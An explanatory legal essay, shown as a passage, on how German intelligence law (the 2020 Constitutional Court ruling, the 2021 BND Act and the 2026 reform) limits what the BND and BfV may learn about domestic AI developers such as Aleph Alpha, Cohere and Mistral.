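# How German, French, Canadian and Australian law limits what intelligence agencies may learn about their own AI companies

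## What a government would want to know about an AI company, and the four legal tests in its way

Intelligence agencies gather information, often in secret, to warn a government of threats and inform its decisions. In a democracy, statutes set out what an agency may collect and about whom. These rules are usually stricter for collection at home than abroad, because legislators wanted to stop governments from spying on their own citizens. Private AI companies now hold knowledge that bears on national security, but their own government may have less freedom to gather information about them than foreign agencies do.

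Germany, France, Canada and Australia each limit what their intelligence agencies may learn about domestic AI companies, but they do so differently. In all four, the issue is *visibility*, meaning regular, reliable government knowledge of a developer's unreleased models and research progress. Visibility matters most for a *frontier AI developer*, a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability.

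### What outsiders cannot see

When a company sells access to a model, outsiders soon learn a good deal about it from customers' complaints, researchers' tests, and scrutiny by journalists and competitors. They have none of these sources for a model that never leaves the company. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) use the term "internal deployment" for cases where a system does real work only for the organisation that built it. They examined the European Union's rules and three American laws or bills from 2025, and concluded that regulators have no reliable, independent way to find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how the company uses them.

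Companies have strong commercial reasons to use their most capable models internally, and the internal version can differ a lot from the one on sale. Staff may use a "helpful-only" model, which complies with any request, including harmful ones that the public version would refuse. The internal model may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as reading the company's private code or launching training runs. An official who had tested only the public version could easily misjudge what the company can do.

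It is harder still to establish how much of a company's research AI carries out. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said AI writes about 90% of the company's code, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Both men chose what to disclose, and the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the research it does. A government would badly want to know the share of research, because a company whose models speed up its research may reach the next model much sooner than its past releases suggest. Outsiders can often see that a company has bought chips, but not what it is training on them. Internal systems also keep changing through further training, with no release date to prompt an assessment.

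A government would also want to know about security incidents, such as a theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), a break-in, or an employee secretly redirecting an internal system to harmful ends. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Otherwise, both states receive summaries of risk without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism for verifying them. They describe a circular problem in which officials need information to oversee developers, but only oversight could force developers to provide it. Nuclear regulators in the United States avoid this problem by keeping inspectors on site. Kwon and Casper's evidence is mainly the text of the rules, so it shows what authorities cannot demand, but officials may well know more from informal contacts.

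A government would want such knowledge early because its own responses are slow. In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about five minutes, and two and a half years later GPT-5 could complete tasks that take a person two hours and 17 minutes. Egan, Michaels and Withers give these figures in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that safeguards take time to develop, so a government that waits for full evidence of a danger may not get it until a disaster happens. Early knowledge would also let a government write narrower rules. The American government could learn about nuclear technology from its own laboratories, but private owners hold almost 94% of the country's AI computing power.

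Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to be insufficient as companies have more to lose from transparency. Their proposals centre on strengthening a civilian testing centre, protecting whistleblowers and drawing up a plan for compulsory information sharing, rather than on intelligence agencies. American security agencies did, however, obtain access to some models before release in 2026. Egan and colleagues concede that too aggressive an approach could stifle the innovation a government hopes to protect.

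### The developers in the four countries

At the end of 2026, no company in the four countries matches the leading American developers. Mistral, in Paris, comes closest. It opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the model at about 1.05 trillion parameters, or weights, and reports that Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone may download it, and Mistral says it is well ahead of any other open-weight model from the United States or Europe.

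Independent tests are less flattering. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Large 4 a score of 38, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). That made it the best model from outside the United States and China, but it scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The French trade publication LeMagIT judged in *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) that Large 4 cannot rival the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Because the weights are open, an agency's analysts can download a released model like anyone else, but they cannot learn anything from it about the model that Mistral is training now.

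Mistral's shareholders come from many countries. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation above €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also invested, as did existing shareholders such as Nvidia, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and the French public investment bank Bpifrance.

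Canada's main developer is Cohere, a Toronto company whose language models businesses and governments can run on their own machines. On 16 September 2026 it signed an agreement to merge with Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) valued the deal at about $20 billion. The combined company is to operate as Cohere, with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. When Cohere announced the signing, the deal still needed final regulatory approvals. Aleph Alpha has moved from developing frontier models to making software for integrating AI, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 中财网. Cohere still trains its own models, but they were weaker than Large 4 in October if Large 4 was then the best model outside the United States and China.

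*Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026) reports that on 29 October the Canadian government committed to buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, in a financing round that could reach $7 billion. Under the terms in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere must keep its Canadian incorporation and headquarters, and the government will pay in stages, with regular reporting on commitments such as jobs and investment. Only one of the five commitments, to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, bears on the safety of the models. As a shareholder on these terms, the government would learn rather little about Cohere's next training run, though it would learn a lot about hiring.

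Germany's other well-known developer, Black Forest Labs, makes image models. It has about 100 staff, works from Freiburg and San Francisco, and reached a valuation of $3.25 billion in December 2025, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). It is near the front of its field, and Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) cites outside rankings that put its newest model above Google's Nano Banana 2.1. It is far behind the leaders in general-purpose AI. The language model that Rombach (2026) presented for the company in December, in *Towards Training Your Language Flow Model from Scratch*, has 8 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Large 4's total, and performs about as well as open-source models of a similar experimental type.

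Australia has no developer of comparable standing. Canva, the Sydney design-software company, builds on Black Forest Labs' models. Australian law on the subject would therefore apply to a future Australian developer or, for now, to the local offices of foreign ones. The legal question already matters in the other three countries. Mistral and Cohere have both just secured money for larger models, and the statutes that would govern access to them are already in force.

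### The legal terms

*Foreign intelligence* is information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign states, organisations or people. *Security intelligence* is information about threats such as espionage, sabotage, terrorism and foreign interference, and agencies usually gather it domestically. A domestic company's progress on its next model is neither of these by itself. A foreign state's attempt to steal the model is a proper subject for both kinds of intelligence, but the agency would then be investigating the thief rather than the company.

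*Targeting* means directing collection at a named person, company or device. *Incidental collection* means picking up information about someone who was not the target. For example, an agency that intercepts a foreign hacking group's communications may find emails from a Paris laboratory it never targeted. Such emails can be valuable, but the agency can't count on finding more, so incidental collection is a poor way to learn about AI companies.

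An agency can collect information covertly, for example by interception, hacking or a secret informant, and try to keep the company from noticing. It can also use a *disclosure order*, a binding demand that a company hand over data it holds. The company knows about the order and can often contest it, but it can be told to produce complete records, whereas an eavesdropper would get fragments. An order would therefore be the better way to obtain test results and training logs. However, legislators have generally designed such orders for telephone and internet companies that hold data about a suspect. A power to demand customer data from a provider does not necessarily extend to the provider's own research.

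A *legal person* is an organisation that the law treats as a person for certain purposes, such as owning property, signing contracts and going to court in its own name. Whether it is also protected against surveillance as human beings are depends on the statute. A law that protects citizens and permanent residents clearly covers a researcher who is one, but perhaps not the company that employs them. Conversely, a foreign engineer who works abroad for a French developer may have little protection even where French law protects the company. Protection also depends on the kind of information. Two researchers' private messages are personal communications, but a log of a training run may contain no personal data, in which case privacy rules would do little to protect it.

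If the Cohere merger closes, researchers in Heidelberg will work for a group with a parent company incorporated in Canada and a second headquarters in Berlin. Whether that employer counts as domestic in Germany, in Canada or in both will depend on the wording of each statute. Some apply according to where a company is incorporated, others according to where its people or machines are.

### The four tests

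In each country, four tests decide whether an agency may learn something about a domestic developer by using its legal powers.

The agency may collect information only for the purposes listed in its statute, which make up its *mandate*. These lists rarely mention the abilities of a company's next AI model, so the agency has to connect those abilities to a listed purpose, such as countering espionage or, under some statutes, protecting economic interests. How much it may learn depends largely on how close that connection has to be. Officers investigating a theft need to know what the thief took, which may include what the model can do, but they do not need monthly reports on its successor. A model that is dangerous in itself, for example because it could help someone make a biological weapon, is harder to fit within the mandate. Legislators mostly had spies, saboteurs and terrorists in mind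 when they defined threats, and a risky product that no one has yet misused fits those definitions poorly.

Even when a subject is clearly within its mandate, an agency may be unable to collect information on it if the company or its staff are protected. A *protected person* is a person or company that a statute shields from an agency's collection, usually because of nationality or location. The agency has to check whether the company is protected and then, separately, whether each employee whose communications it wants is protected. Protection may bar one agency from any targeting while leaving another free to act, or it may only raise the level of approval that the agency needs.

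That approval is the *authorisation*, which may have to come from a court, a minister or an independent body. The applicant usually has to present facts that point to a particular threat or need, and a general wish to stay informed is seldom enough. The agency therefore needs facts about the inside of a company before it may look there, a version of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper found in AI regulation. An authorisation also tends to name a specific target and to expire, so it suits investigating an incident much better than steadily observing a research programme.

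Finally, the law must allow someone to receive and keep the result. An agency may have to delete what it has picked up about a protected person, or remove names before it circulates a report. It often needs a separate legal basis to share information with a ministry, an AI institute or an allied service. An agency that comes across a large training run while looking for a spy could therefore know more about the developer than the minister for AI does, but have no lawful way to pass the information on.

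## Germany's foreign intelligence service: the 2020 constitutional ruling and the laws of 2021 and 2026

Germany divides its intelligence work between the BND, which handles foreign intelligence, and the BfV, which handles domestic intelligence. Section 1(2) of the BND Act assigns the BND to gather information about foreign countries that is important to German foreign and security policy. A Heidelberg company's progress on its next model is not information about a foreign country, so this mandate gives the BND almost no basis for gathering information about a German AI developer.

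The BND nevertheless comes across German companies' communications, because it taps cables in bulk and those cables carry both German and foreign traffic. Much of the law on the BND therefore deals with what it must do with the German traffic. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) set out the principles in 2020, and two large pieces of legislation have followed.

### The judgment of 19 May 2020

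The case, 1 BvR 2835/17, concerned a December 2016 amendment to the BND Act that allowed the BND to intercept communications between foreigners abroad without suspecting anyone in particular. The BND could intercept them from cables inside Germany and from points outside the country. It copied data from a network, filtered out the communications of Germans and of people in Germany, ran search terms over the rest and gave the hits to analysts. It also studied *traffic data*, the record of who contacted whom, when and by what route, and could run search terms from partner services.

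The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020* (2020) lists eight complainants. One was Reporters sans frontières, the press freedom organisation based in Paris. The other seven were individuals, most of them journalists working outside Germany, who feared for the confidentiality of their contacts. One of the seven was a German citizen who worked abroad for a foreign organisation.

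The court rejected the federal government's argument that the complainants could not invoke German fundamental rights. Article 1(3) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes fundamental rights binding on the legislature, the executive and the courts, and it contains no exception for what they do abroad. The BND is therefore bound wherever its targets live, because it acts for the German state. The protection may differ in strength outside Germany, but the privacy of telecommunications in Article 10(1) and the freedom of the press in Article 5(1) protect foreigners in other countries against German surveillance.

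The 2016 law failed on a formal ground as well as on substance. The Basic Law requires a statute that restricts a fundamental right to name that right. The legislators deliberately named no rights in the 2016 law because they believed that foreigners abroad had no fundamental rights that it could restrict.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that bulk interception is an exceptional power, which the constitution permits only for gathering foreign intelligence and only by "an authority that lacks operational powers", meaning one that can't itself act against the people it watches. Within Germany, surveillance without specific grounds remains impermissible. A German government that wanted to follow its AI companies' research therefore could not simply extend the BND's bulk collection to domestic traffic, even with a majority in parliament.

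The court required a new statute to name the purposes of surveillance and divide the work into defined operations, each tied to a purpose. The statute also had to provide for removing the data of Germans and of people in Germany, limit how long the BND could store traffic data, and set special conditions for targeting individuals. It had to protect confidential relationships, such as those between journalists and their sources, and the core of private life.

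The BND may pass on personal data from bulk interception only to protect interests of particularly great weight, and only where there is an identifiable danger or a sufficiently specific suspicion of a crime. Reports to the federal government are exempt if they serve purely to inform its political decisions. If the BND learned from foreign traffic that a hostile state had copied a German company's unreleased model, it could therefore tell the Chancellery as political intelligence. It would have to meet the higher threshold to give a regulator personal data from the same intercept. If it had collected the data solely to inform the government, it generally could not pass them on at all. Similar conditions apply to exchanging data with allied services.

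Finally, the judgment required two kinds of independent control. A body resembling a court had to review the key steps of surveillance and make binding decisions. An administrative body had to check the legality of the whole process by random inspection. Both needed their own budget, staff and procedures, and the BND could not block their oversight by citing promises of secrecy to foreign partners. The court allowed the old provisions to remain in force until 31 December 2021 at the latest.

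### What the 2021 Act excludes

The German government's bill of January 2021, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des BND-Gesetzes*, was meant to implement this judgment and rulings of the Federal Administrative Court. The resulting Act took effect on 1 January 2022.

Its central provision, Section 19, allows the BND to process the content of communications of foreigners abroad either to give the federal government political information or to detect internationally significant threats from abroad at an early stage. Each operation must have a stated purpose, subject, geographical focus and duration. The BND may collect content only by using search terms. It may not cover more than 30% of existing telecommunications networks, and Section 19(9) forbids it to use this surveillance to gain competitive advantages for German business.

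Section 19(7), the most important rule for a domestic AI company, prohibits the BND from collecting, in this form of surveillance, the personal data of German citizens, domestic legal persons and anyone in Germany. The BND must use automated filters to remove such data as far as technology allows, and must delete what the filters catch. A company such as Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg is protected as a domestic legal person. Its German researchers are protected even when they travel abroad, and its foreign researchers are protected while they are in Germany.

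There are two exceptions. First, if protected data get past the filters, the BND may keep them if there are factual indications that using them could avert a considerable danger to someone's life, limb or freedom, or to the security of Germany or certain allied states. Second, Section 26 is more lenient on traffic data than Section 19 is on content. The BND may process traffic data from automated exchanges between machines that have no direct connection to a human conversation, and other protected traffic data if it immediately makes the identifying details unrecognisable.

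The exception for machines could in principle cover some of the signalling between an AI company's data centres. An analyst might infer from this signalling that two sites were exchanging a lot of data. That would be weak evidence of a training run, since copying a backup could look much the same, and it would not show what the model can do.

The Act also lets the BND hack computers, but Section 34 limits this power to the systems of foreigners abroad, so the BND cannot use it on a German developer's servers in Germany.

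### When a company has fundamental rights

A later statute could repeal Section 19(7). The remaining protection would then depend on Article 19(3) of the Basic Law, which extends fundamental rights to domestic legal persons as far as the nature of each right allows. Companies can hold the right to privacy of telecommunications, since they write emails and make calls, but human dignity belongs only to human beings.

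Whether German courts treat a company as domestic depends mainly on where its actual centre of management is. The nationality of its shareholders does not matter, so a developer run from Freiburg would keep its protection even if its majority owner were American. Companies that the German state controls generally cannot invoke fundamental rights, because the state would then hold rights against itself. In 2011 the Constitutional Court extended the protection to companies from other EU countries if they have a sufficient connection to Germany, and the 2020 judgment considered the same extension for Reporters sans frontières, a French association.

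These rules would treat parts of Cohere differently after its merger with Aleph Alpha. A German subsidiary managed from Heidelberg would count as domestic. The parent, headquartered in Toronto, probably would not, although its lawyers could cite the planned second headquarters in Berlin to argue that it should. Any researcher in Heidelberg or Berlin would be protected regardless of which company in the group employed them.

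The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that people who assert their own rights keep them even when they act for a foreign legal entity, such as their employer. The BND had treated people who communicated on behalf of foreign organisations only as representatives of those organisations, which would have left a German engineer at a Californian laboratory unprotected in work emails.

Mistral is a French company, not a domestic legal person under Section 19(7), so the categorical ban that protects a Heidelberg developer from the BND does not cover Mistral's communications outside Germany. The BND would still need one of the permitted purposes, would have to respect the ban on economic espionage, and would face special restrictions on singling out EU citizens. Even so, German law gives the BND more room to learn about Mistral than about a German competitor.

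Article 10 protects communications in transit, so it does not cover a log of a training run stored on a company's own disk, though other rights do. The Constitutional Court protects trade secrets under the freedom of occupation in Article 12, and secretly copying the log would require a separate legal basis for breaking into the computer.

### How the filters fail

An automatic filter cannot check a person's nationality or a company's registration, so it has to rely on clues such as telephone country codes, domain endings and the apparent location of an internet address. A call from a German landline is easy to recognise as domestic, but an email from an engineer in Freiburg may be much harder, particularly if the company rents its mail service from an American provider and its address ends in ".ai", the country code of the Caribbean island of Anguilla. AI companies are probably among the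 domestic firms whose messages a filter is most likely to misclassify as foreign.

The 2021 Act requires the BND to keep its filters state of the art. If protected data get through anyway and an analyst recognises them, the BND must delete them at once, unless the exception for considerable dangers applies. For example, it would have to delete an email about a model's test scores, but could keep one showing that someone was about to use the model to attack a power station.

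The procedure depends on someone noticing the error, so an English-language message between two engineers with no visible link to Germany could remain in the system for some time. But the BND would have collected it by accident, and could not lawfully search for more from the same sender once it knew who the sender was.

### Traffic between Germany and abroad

If a researcher in Heidelberg writes to a colleague in Toronto, Section 19 does not apply because one end of the conversation is in Germany. The BND must instead use the Article 10 Act, usually called the G 10 Act. Its Section 5 permits bulk surveillance of international traffic for a fixed list of dangers, including armed attack, international terrorism, the spread of weapons and, since 2015, serious cyberattacks with a connection to Germany.

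The search terms must be suitable for investigating the listed danger. They may not contain identifiers that would target particular lines. Foreign lines are exempt from this ban only if the BND can rule out targeting lines whose owners or regular users are German citizens. The BND may therefore search international traffic for the signature of a piece of malware, but may not enter the Heidelberg laboratory's phone number or email address. The Act also limits the BND to monitoring 20% of transmission capacity. The Interior Ministry orders the surveillance, and the G 10 Commission, whose members the parliamentary oversight committee appoints, must approve it.

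On 8 October 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled on the power to look for cyberattacks in this way. It accepted the aim, because attacks from abroad can do grave damage to the state and to essential services, but it found the safeguards too weak. The statute did not ensure that the BND removed purely domestic communications, which can end up in international traffic because data sent between two German cities often cross a border. It gave foreigners abroad too little protection for the core of their private lives, and it let the BND destroy the records of its own surveillance too early for proper inspection. The G 10 Commission, whose members hold honorary posts, did not provide the court-like control that the Constitution requires.

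The cyber power is also the one most relevant to AI companies. It could cover a foreign state's attempt to steal model weights over the internet, and the BND might then see some of the data being stolen. The court allowed the provision to remain in force until 31 December 2026 at the latest. Beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026) gave this deadline as one reason the Bundestag voted on a new law in November, along with the government's concern about Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations. It added that tips from foreign services had been decisive in preventing several attacks in Germany, and that the government wanted to end this dependence.

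### The reform of November 2026

The new law does much more than repair the cyber provision. The federal cabinet adopted the bill on 12 August. Großwald's *Berlin's Cabinet Adopts the Intelligence Reform Giving BND and BfV Active Measures* describes it as a single act containing a new statute for the BfV, a new BND Act and the first separate statute for the Independent Control Council. Peter Schantz, a lawyer and former senior ministry official, assessed the BND part for a civil liberties organisation in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026). He wrote that the July draft ran to 707 pages and gave the BND's legal rules an entirely new basis, but that the time for comment was unreasonably short.

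The Bundestag passed the bill on 13 November by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions. It adopted the government's text (printed paper 21/7868) in an amended version (21/9161), according to the Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). All the votes in favour came from the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats. The far-right AfD and the Left voted against, and most Greens abstained. The BND's new powers had broader support than the result suggests, because the Green deputy Konstantin von Notz said that his group supported the BND Act and the new system of control, and that its objections were to the part on the domestic service.

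#### Powers inside Germany

A foreign intelligence service sometimes has reason to operate domestically, for instance when a foreign agent is living in Berlin. The reform allows the BND to enter private homes in Germany. Three days before the vote, the coalition added an advance check, but Leisegang and Biselli (2026), in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen*, expected the check to have little effect. They published the coalition's nearly 100 pages of amendments on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org.

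The bill also allowed the BND to use video surveillance systems belonging to other authorities and private operators. The amendments restrict this to the cameras needed in each individual case. These could include cameras at the entrance to an AI company's offices, which might help the BND follow a suspected foreign agent. The footage would show who visits the company and when, but almost nothing about its models.

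These powers bring the BND physically closer to German companies, but the constitutional limit on its task has not changed. In 2020 the Bundesverfassungsgericht derived the BND's role from the federation's competence for foreign affairs. That competence covers intelligence on foreign and security policy and the early detection of dangers that originate abroad and are serious enough to affect Germany's international position. A foreign spy inside an AI company or a foreign state's theft of a dangerous model could meet this description, but a German company's ordinary research does not, no matter how capable the resulting model is. If the BND reads a suspected agent's laptop, it may well find files about an unreleased model, but it would obtain them as a by-product of the investigation.

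One dispute over the draft was how freely the BND may use such by-products. The Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, complained that lawyers would be protected only from *targeted* surveillance, and that the BND could in some cases evaluate what it had accidentally picked up from their conversations with clients. Leisegang and Biselli report that the coalition's amendments improved the protection of people bound to professional secrecy. AI researchers' employment contracts oblige them to keep secrets, but the law does not treat their conversations as confidential as it does those between lawyers and clients.

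The German section of Reporters sans frontières, whose parent organisation had won the 2020 case, also campaigned against the draft. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, Mihr, Jung and Härting (2026) objected in July that the BND would be able to store the content of communications for six months. They also criticised the draft for dropping the G 10 Act's limit on volume, ban on certain search terms and list of permitted purposes.

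For AI companies, the search terms would matter more than the volume. Without the ban, the protection of a Heidelberg laboratory's emails to Toronto would depend on the remaining rules about whom the BND may target. The objection was to the July draft, which went through the cabinet and was amended by the coalition before the vote. The limits that the court set in 2020 still apply, whatever the wording of the new Act.

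#### Active measures

Until now the BND has gathered information and left others to act on it. On the day of the vote, Rath (2026) reported in *BND und Verfassungsschutz* that the reform allows the BND to intervene itself, for example by disabling the computers of state hackers who are attacking Germany. According to Großwald, the cabinet's version would also let the BND counter immediate threats it came across in its operations and, under defined conditions and with the Control Council's approval, sabotage weapons facilities.

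Nina Warken, the minister in the Chancellery responsible for the BND, gave the Bundestag the example of a state hacking group that is extracting data from firms in Germany, where the BND responds by shutting down the group's servers. If the group were stealing model weights from an AI company, the BND would have a reason to examine the servers before shutting them down and might find the weights there. It would then hold a German company's unreleased model without having targeted the company. Whether it could legally keep and test the model would be a separate question, and the operation's purpose of stopping the theft would do little to justify it.

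The constitutional difficulty comes from the 2020 judgment, in which the Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted bulk interception partly because the BND could not act on what it found. The court also allowed the federation to assign the BND early detection only as long as no operational powers followed from that task. A service that reads foreign traffic in bulk and then disables someone's servers no longer fits this reasoning.

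Warken gave the government's answer at the first reading in September, arguing that the BND could not responsibly stand by when it saw a particularly serious threat that no other authority could avert, according to *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht* (Hausding, 2026). The Social Democrat Sonja Eichwede added in November that active measures and intrusions into computer systems would all be checked in advance.

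These safeguards make abuse less likely, but they don't answer the court's point about combining the two powers in one authority. A better defence might be that disabling a hacker's server abroad is very different from arresting or searching the people whose messages the BND has read, and that the federation also has authority over defence. The court has not yet ruled on that argument. Some opponents went further and saw the reform as the end of Germany's separation of police and intelligence, though their criticism was mainly about the domestic service.

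#### The Independent Control Council

The 2021 Act created the Control Council (Unabhängiger Kontrollrat) in response to the demand for two kinds of control. Six members, drawn from the judges of Germany's highest civil and criminal court and its highest administrative court, form a court-like panel that reviews the BND's surveillance orders before they take effect. An administrative branch inspects the BND's practice. The Berlin think tank interface pointed out that, before the 2026 reform, the Council supervised only the BND's technical collection and so did not oversee officers' recruitment of human sources.

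The reform gives the Council its own statute and transfers oversight of the intelligence services to it. According to Hausding, Warken said this strengthens both legal and parliamentary oversight. The reform also addresses the court's criticism of the G 10 Commission. Mihr and colleagues, however, considered the Council in the July draft too weak. Leisegang and Biselli wrote that the bill expanded powers while restricting oversight, and that the late amendments increased oversight only slightly.

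A body of experienced judges gives an AI company real protection against the BND stretching its mandate, because the judges can refuse an order that cites a foreign danger as a pretext for watching a domestic laboratory. But they work in secret, so the company could not tell them that a supposed espionage case was really about its research.

### Timetable and the prospect of another ruling

The law's opponents expect it to come before the Federal Constitutional Court again. In the final debate, the AfD's Christian Wirth claimed that every expert at the parliamentary hearing had found large parts of the bill unconstitutional, in a speech reproduced in Bundestäglich's *Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). Wirth's party opposed the bill, but Leisegang and Biselli also reported that experts and civil society groups considered the government's bill unconstitutional, and did not expect the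 amendments to change that view. The government maintains that the reform carries out the court's requirements. The provisions on oversight and international traffic do so, but no ruling required giving the BND the power to take active measures.

The Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026) reported on 1 October that the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the state governments, had asked for changes before the vote. A federal statute returns to the Bundesrat after the Bundestag adopts it, and then needs the Federal President's signature and publication in the official gazette. As of 6 December 2026, neither a Bundesrat decision on the adopted version nor a date of entry into force was publicly known. Until the new law takes effect, the 2021 Act continues to apply, including its exclusion of domestic legal persons. If the new law takes effect only after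 31 December, the BND will temporarily lose its power to search traffic between Germany and other countries for cyberattacks.

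## Germany's domestic service and the new duties of companies to hand over data

The BfV works inside Germany, so it cannot operate under a rule like the one that bars the BND from collecting German companies' data. German AI developers have to rely instead on the limits of the BfV's mandate. The 2026 reform does little to extend that mandate to technology companies' own work, but it gives the BfV new ways to demand data from them for its investigations into other matters.

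### What the BfV may investigate

Under the Act that applies until the reform takes effect, the BfV's subjects are efforts to overturn the democratic constitutional order or endanger the state, espionage and other hostile activity for a foreign power, violence that endangers Germany's foreign relations, and efforts directed against peaceful relations between peoples. In everyday terms, these are extremism, terrorism, espionage, sabotage and foreign interference.

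The reform calls each of these subjects a *Bedrohung*, or threat. In *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts*, Görlitz (2026) lists what the July draft counted as a threat: anti-constitutional efforts, activities that endanger security, the work of foreign intelligence services, and "function-endangering" activities. Görlitz wrote for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group whose constitutional complaints led to two of the rulings behind the reform.

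A company's technical progress is not on this list, so the BfV has no reason to investigate a laboratory merely because it has trained a much better model than its last one. The BfV may investigate an engineer at an AI laboratory whom a foreign service has recruited, and may learn something about an unreleased model in the process. It may also investigate extremists who plan an attack with the help of a chatbot. A government that wanted to stretch the mandate to cover a dangerous model that nobody has misused might try the function-endangering category, although the word "activities" more naturally means harmful conduct than a risky product.

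The reform does mention AI as a subject for intelligence, but in the BND's statute. According to BDI's *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026), the response of the main federation of German industry, the July draft lists AI among the BND's fields of threat, together with disruptive and military technologies. Since the BND's task remains foreign intelligence, this helps it follow laboratories in China rather than in Germany. The BfV provisions that BDI welcomes protect companies by giving them information. They allow the BfV to warn businesses about espionage and to share personal data that businesses need to defend themselves.

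The BfV may not use all of its powers against a threat just because the threat is listed. In a 2022 ruling on Bavaria's domestic service, the Federal Constitutional Court required sufficient indications that an effort needs watching and that the particular measure is necessary in the individual case. The July draft turned this requirement into threat levels. A threat is "significant" when facts indicate that it could harm the interests the BfV protects, and the most intrusive methods require a higher level. Görlitz objects that any crime committed in pursuit of the aim, even putting up stickers, would automatically make a threat significant, and that the court had already criticised such automatic rules in Hesse's law.

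Systematic concealment would also normally point to a significant threat. Görlitz warns that ordinary IT security can look like concealment, and AI laboratories encrypt their files and keep projects secret even from their own staff. Under the draft, however, concealment only affects how serious an existing threat is considered, so a laboratory's secrecy would not be a reason to start investigating it.

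Parliament can add to the BfV's mandate. Days before the vote, the coalition introduced an amendment allowing the BfV to investigate organised crime that supports anti-constitutional efforts. Leisegang and Biselli explain in *An welchen Stellen Union und SPD die Geheimdienstreform ausbauen* that the link to such efforts need not be very concrete, because the BfV may rely on experience that criminal networks of a certain kind tend to support them. A similar amendment for dangerous technology would be easy to draft, but it would have to meet the Constitutional Court's requirement of evidence of a threat.

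### The separation of police and intelligence

German intelligence services may watch people but not arrest them. DW's *Unconstitutional?* (2026) traces this division to the crimes of the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, which could both spy on people and lock them up. In April 1949 the western Allies' military governors allowed the future federal government to set up an office to collect information on subversion, as long as it had no police authority.

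German lawyers call the principle the *Trennungsgebot*, or separation rule. According to an earlier expert paper for the Bundestag, it separates the intelligence services from the police, prosecutors and other authorities that can use executive powers against citizens. The BfV's current Act denies it police powers and forbids it to ask the police for measures that it could not take itself. Lawyers disagree about how much of this the constitution requires, but in 2013 the Constitutional Court derived one limit from fundamental rights, ruling that police and intelligence services may exchange personal data only in exceptional cases.

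Because the BfV cannot act on what it learns, the court lets it start watching earlier than the police could, before there is a concrete danger. It can therefore start investigating a suspected spy at a laboratory before such a danger exists, but it cannot search the building or stop a training run.

The reform weakens the first half of this bargain. According to beck-aktuell, the adopted law lets the BfV respond to special threats by disabling weapons or explosives, redirecting or blocking data during a cyberattack, deleting or falsifying data stored for a threatening purpose, and feeding false information to those involved. The BfV may also secretly enter homes, but only with advance approval. These powers are of little use against an AI developer. The BfV might delete a stolen copy of a model from a hacker's server, but the developer does not store its own copy for a threatening purpose.

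Görlitz argues that a service with such powers can no longer claim the right to start watching earlier than the police. If the Constitutional Court agreed, the BfV would have to give up the new powers or meet stricter conditions before it collects information. The conditions for demanding data from companies would probably become stricter too. The detectives' union BDK (2026) welcomed stronger services but asked for clarity where their tasks overlap with those of the police and the courts.

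DW reports that Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt defended the change, arguing that sabotage, espionage and cyberattacks by foreign powers require new responses, and spoke of turning the two services into "real intelligence agencies". The reform aims the new measures at objects and computer systems and leaves arrests to the police, so it does not recreate a secret police of the old kind. This reasonably answers the historical objection, but not Görlitz's point about early surveillance.

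### Which companies have to answer

The BfV could already demand certain customer data from airlines, banks, and telephone and internet companies. The reform extends these disclosure orders, and the adopted law covers payment firms, platforms and carmakers, among others. The finer details below come from the July draft and the cabinet's version of 12 August, and the coalition may have changed parts of them before the vote.

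Under the cabinet's version, carmakers, and secondarily workshops, would have to provide data such as a vehicle's location, speed and mileage, and which seats were occupied, according to *Data on demand* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields for its clients. The duties extend to technical payment services, companies with obligations against money laundering, and card networks when a bank abroad issued the card. BDI also lists postal, transport and logistics companies, and private operators of cameras in places open to the public. The BND Act contains parallel orders for the foreign service.

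BDI points out that the duties apply only to particular kinds of provider. To get data from an AI developer, the BfV would have to show that the company belongs to one of the listed groups and holds the kind of data that group must provide. It would not be enough that the company's work matters to national security.

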